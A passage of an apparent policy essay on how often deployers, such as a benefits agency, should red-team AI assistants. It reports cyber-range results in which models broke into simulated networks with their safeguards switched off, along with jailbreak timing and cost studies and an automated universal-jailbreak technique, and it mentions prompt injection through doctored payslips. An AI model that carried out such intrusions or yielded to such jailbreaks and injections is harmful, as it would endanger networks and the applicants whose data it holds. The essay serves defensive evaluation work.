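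Attackers' tools are improving quickly too. AISI measures this partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

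AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median time and cost as 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

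An attacker using the public version of either model would probably be less successful, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

The change from no successes to complete success may also exaggerate the improvement in skill, because an attack succeeds only if the model completes every stage. If an attack has ten stages and the chance of completing each rises from 70% to 97%, the chance of completing all ten rises from about 3% to 74%. The security company Irregular found a large but less dramatic improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On another set, neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

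AISI also estimates the length of the longest security tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time for this length from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the earlier rate and 5.9 times as long at the later one. AISI says later models exceeded its earlier trends.

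Attackers who cannot get past a company's safeguards may be able to use a model with downloadable weights, since they can remove its safeguards. AISI found in July 2026 that two leading such models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so at that rate a downloadable model of similar skill would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in capability. If they do, the agency's March exercise could be out of date within weeks.

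These tests involved ordinary networks, so their results apply more to the agency's upload page and mail server than to hidden text in payslips. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen the rise since September, but that none of the weaknesses exploited was new. A yearly exercise could have found many of them. If an organisation already has many unfixed findings, fixing them would probably do more good than testing again sooner.

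### Defences that take longer to break

Some defences are also improving. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks, which work for many harmful requests. An expert took 10 minutes to break the first system's protection against biological misuse, using a publicly known method. Breaking the second system's took more than seven hours and required a new method.

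The improvement was uneven. AISI had broken every system it had tested by then, and basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent ones. Protection was usually weaker outside biological misuse, and depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into its defences.

For the latest AISI figure, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This is slightly less than seven hours, but the two figures concern different kinds of request. Hacking had been less well defended than biology, so the six-hour figure may mean that stronger protection has spread to hacking.

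Other researchers measure the cost of an attack in money. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that attacks broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, so that model was not safe despite passing FAR.AI's test.

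These results are a good reason to keep one long exercise. A one-hour check at every release would have caught the weakness that took 10 minutes to exploit but missed the one that took seven hours. As defences improve, short tests will find less, even if an organisation runs them more often. The number of hours an expert needs to break a system may also become a poor measure of its safety. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and an attacker with such a tool needs money more than expertise.

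### Which changes should trigger a test

OMB expects US agencies to reassess a high-impact system after a significant modification, but an agency often can't tell whether a change is significant until it has tested the system again. The practical answer is to run inexpensive automated tests after every change and to list in advance which changes also need human testers.

| Change | Example at the benefits agency | What to test |
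|---|---|---|
| New model or version | The developer retires the old model | All automated attacks, then ten person-days by hand |
| New tool, permission or data source | The assistant can now change an applicant's bank details | All automated attacks, then ten person-days on the new power |
| New purpose or new users | Investigators start using it to rank suspected fraud | A new scope, and usually a full exercise |
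| Less human review | Batches grow from 50 letters to 100 | A drill with wrong drafts about invented applicants |
| New instructions or filter settings | Engineers add a paragraph about housing costs | Automated attacks and ordinary documents, with testers only if the results get worse |
| New attack or incident | Another agency reports a leak through photographed documents | That type of attack, within three days |

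The list should include changes to people's work, such as a bigger batch of letters, because engineers may not think of these as changes to the AI system. The manager who runs the assistant should not decide alone whether a change belongs on the list. To catch changes that the developer doesn't announce, the agency can keep running its morning check with 20 ordinary documents.

Automated tests will sometimes raise false alarms. If each test had a 5% chance of doing so, an agency that ran one after each of 24 changes a year would have about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm. Engineers should therefore rerun the attack that caused an alarm before they call the testers, but hold back the new version until they know whether the alarm was real.

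### What each schedule catches and costs

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the agency makes 24 changes a year, three of which need ten person-days of human testing. A full exercise takes five people three weeks, or 75 person-days. The automated tests use 600 runs at each release, or 200 a night if the agency runs them continuously.

| Schedule | Work in a year | What it catches best | What it misses |
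|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly human exercise | 75 person-days and 2,500 runs | Routes nobody had listed, and failures of human review | Weaknesses that appear after the testers leave |
| Human tests after defined changes | 30 person-days | Weaknesses that come with a new model or tool | New attacks on an unchanged system |
| Automated tests at every release | 12 person-days and 14,400 runs | Old weaknesses that return | Attacks and harms that nobody has programmed |
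| Continuous automated testing | 50 person-days and 73,000 runs | Changes the developer made without notice | Attacks and harms that nobody has programmed |
| Yearly exercise, change-triggered tests and release tests | 117 person-days and 16,900 runs | Most of the above | New attacks that appear between tests |

If weaknesses appear at random through the year and the yearly exercise finds all of them, each stays undiscovered for an average of six months. Quarterly exercises would cut this to six weeks but take 300 person-days. If the agency instead keeps the yearly exercise and adds release and change-triggered tests that catch 70% of weaknesses before they reach applicants, the average falls to about eight weeks and the combined work takes 117 person-days. If the added tests catch only 30%, the average is still more than four months. The agency could estimate the share these tests catch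 by planting weaknesses, as in the main exercise.

The combined schedule is probably the best value for most deployers. Continuous testing makes more sense for a large service, or for one whose developer often changes the model without warning. At 8 cents to a dollar per run, 73,000 runs would cost about $6,000 to $73,000, and staff would still have to sort the alerts.

Deployers can also use tests that other organisations run. Gray Swan, which organised the 2025 attack competition, tests new models as they come out and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps its test questions private so that developers don't train on them. In November 2026, its chemical misuse test got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time in a single attempt, compared with 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers prompt injection as well as jailbreaks.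 An agency can use such results to avoid adopting a weak model, but they don't cover the agency's own permissions or case files.

### Continuous checks on US government systems

The US government has been moving from periodic to continuous security checks for years. Cloud providers traditionally scan their systems once a month. In 2026, FedRAMP proposed that providers in its newer scheme should check samples of their most sensitive systems every day, and anything likely to drift from its intended settings at least once a week. For the least sensitive systems, the intervals were a week and a month. FedRAMP kept a yearly scan by an independent assessor and also allows for an assessment when a provider requests a significant change. This mix of checks is close to the combined schedule in the table, although scanning for known software flaws is much easier to automate than searching for new ways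 to fool a language model.

More frequent checking can cause delays if each change needs a new approval. *Outpaced*, an August 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines the Authorization to Operate, the federal government's formal process for assessing and approving software. In 2013 OMB set 2017 as the deadline for moving to a more dynamic approach. CSET finds that, despite later reforms, the process is still a major barrier to delivering secure systems quickly. The report quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software problems had contributed to civilian deaths while critical fixes waited for approval.

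CSET is mainly concerned with the military, but a benefits agency could make the same mistake. If every change to the assistant's permissions required a full exercise, the payslip repair would have waited months. Engineers should be able to switch off a dangerous function immediately and release a repair as soon as it passes its own retest. The wider automated tests can follow within days.

### Preventing a formality

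Critics have long worried that organisations will use red teaming for show. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting it as a cure for every AI risk came close to "security theater". A year later, Majumdar and colleagues repeated the concern and noted that the field still had not agreed on what an exercise should cover or how to judge it.

At the benefits agency, for example, two testers could spend two days typing old attacks into the chat window, never upload a document, and report no serious findings. The agency would file the report and comply with any rule that says only "conduct red teaming every year". Under a monthly rule, it would repeat the same inadequate test twelve times a year.

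Supporters of mandatory exercises can reply that a better rule would prevent most of this:

- **Minimum content.** The testers must attack every route by which outside text reaches the model, include honest mistakes, and retest repairs. Organisations may treat a minimum as a maximum, so the rule should also reserve part of the time for attacks that the testers choose freely.
- **Publication.** The deployer publishes the length of the exercise, the testers' access, everything it excluded, and the share of findings it repaired on time. It leaves out the attacks themselves. Publishing only the number of findings would reward an agency for hiring weak testers.
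- **Independent testers.** Someone other than the assistant's manager chooses the testers, and they can state publicly if the agency removed material from their report.

There is little direct evidence that these measures work together, but past programmes suggest that rules should concentrate on what happens after the report. Testers of US weapon systems found serious weaknesses, but one programme then repaired only 1 of 20. The share of findings repaired and retested is therefore probably the most useful figure to publish. A regulator could also rerun a few attacks from a sample of reports, which would be cheap and would make it risky to claim falsely that a weakness had been repaired.

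### Too few testers, and deployers too small to hire them

A yearly duty could require more testers than a country has. If 1,000 high-impact systems each needed 75 person-days, the work would occupy about 340 people full-time, each working 220 days a year. Roughly 200 of them would need security or machine-learning skills, and the rest would be people such as former caseworkers and claimants. The combined schedule would raise the total to about 530. If every organisation had the same 31 March deadline, most would want testers in the same few weeks. A regulator should therefore spread the deadlines over the year and start with the systems that could do the most harm.

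AI can do some of this work. In July 2026 AISI described using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. The model runs that broke into Zero Energy cost a few hundred dollars each, far less than weeks of an expert's time, although a deployer using public models would have to deal with the models' safeguards. Such tools could take over much of the ordinary network testing, but people would still have to judge whether a confusing letter would make someone give up on a valid claim.

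A small deployer, such as a town with 800 claimants and one engineer, can't spend 75 person-days a year testing an assistant, but its assistant can still send a claimant's new address to a former partner. Exempting small organisations would give those claimants less protection because of where they live.

If 30 towns bought the same assistant, they could share one full exercise, and each town's share would be two and a half person-days. Each town might then spend three more days on its own permissions, documents and review procedures. The vendor should run the automated tests at every release, because it controls the releases and can spread the cost over all its customers.

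A town that can't afford even this could rent a simpler assistant that drafts letters from details a caseworker types in and cannot open case files or send mail. It would save less staff time, but testers could check it in a few days, and it would never read a doctored payslip.
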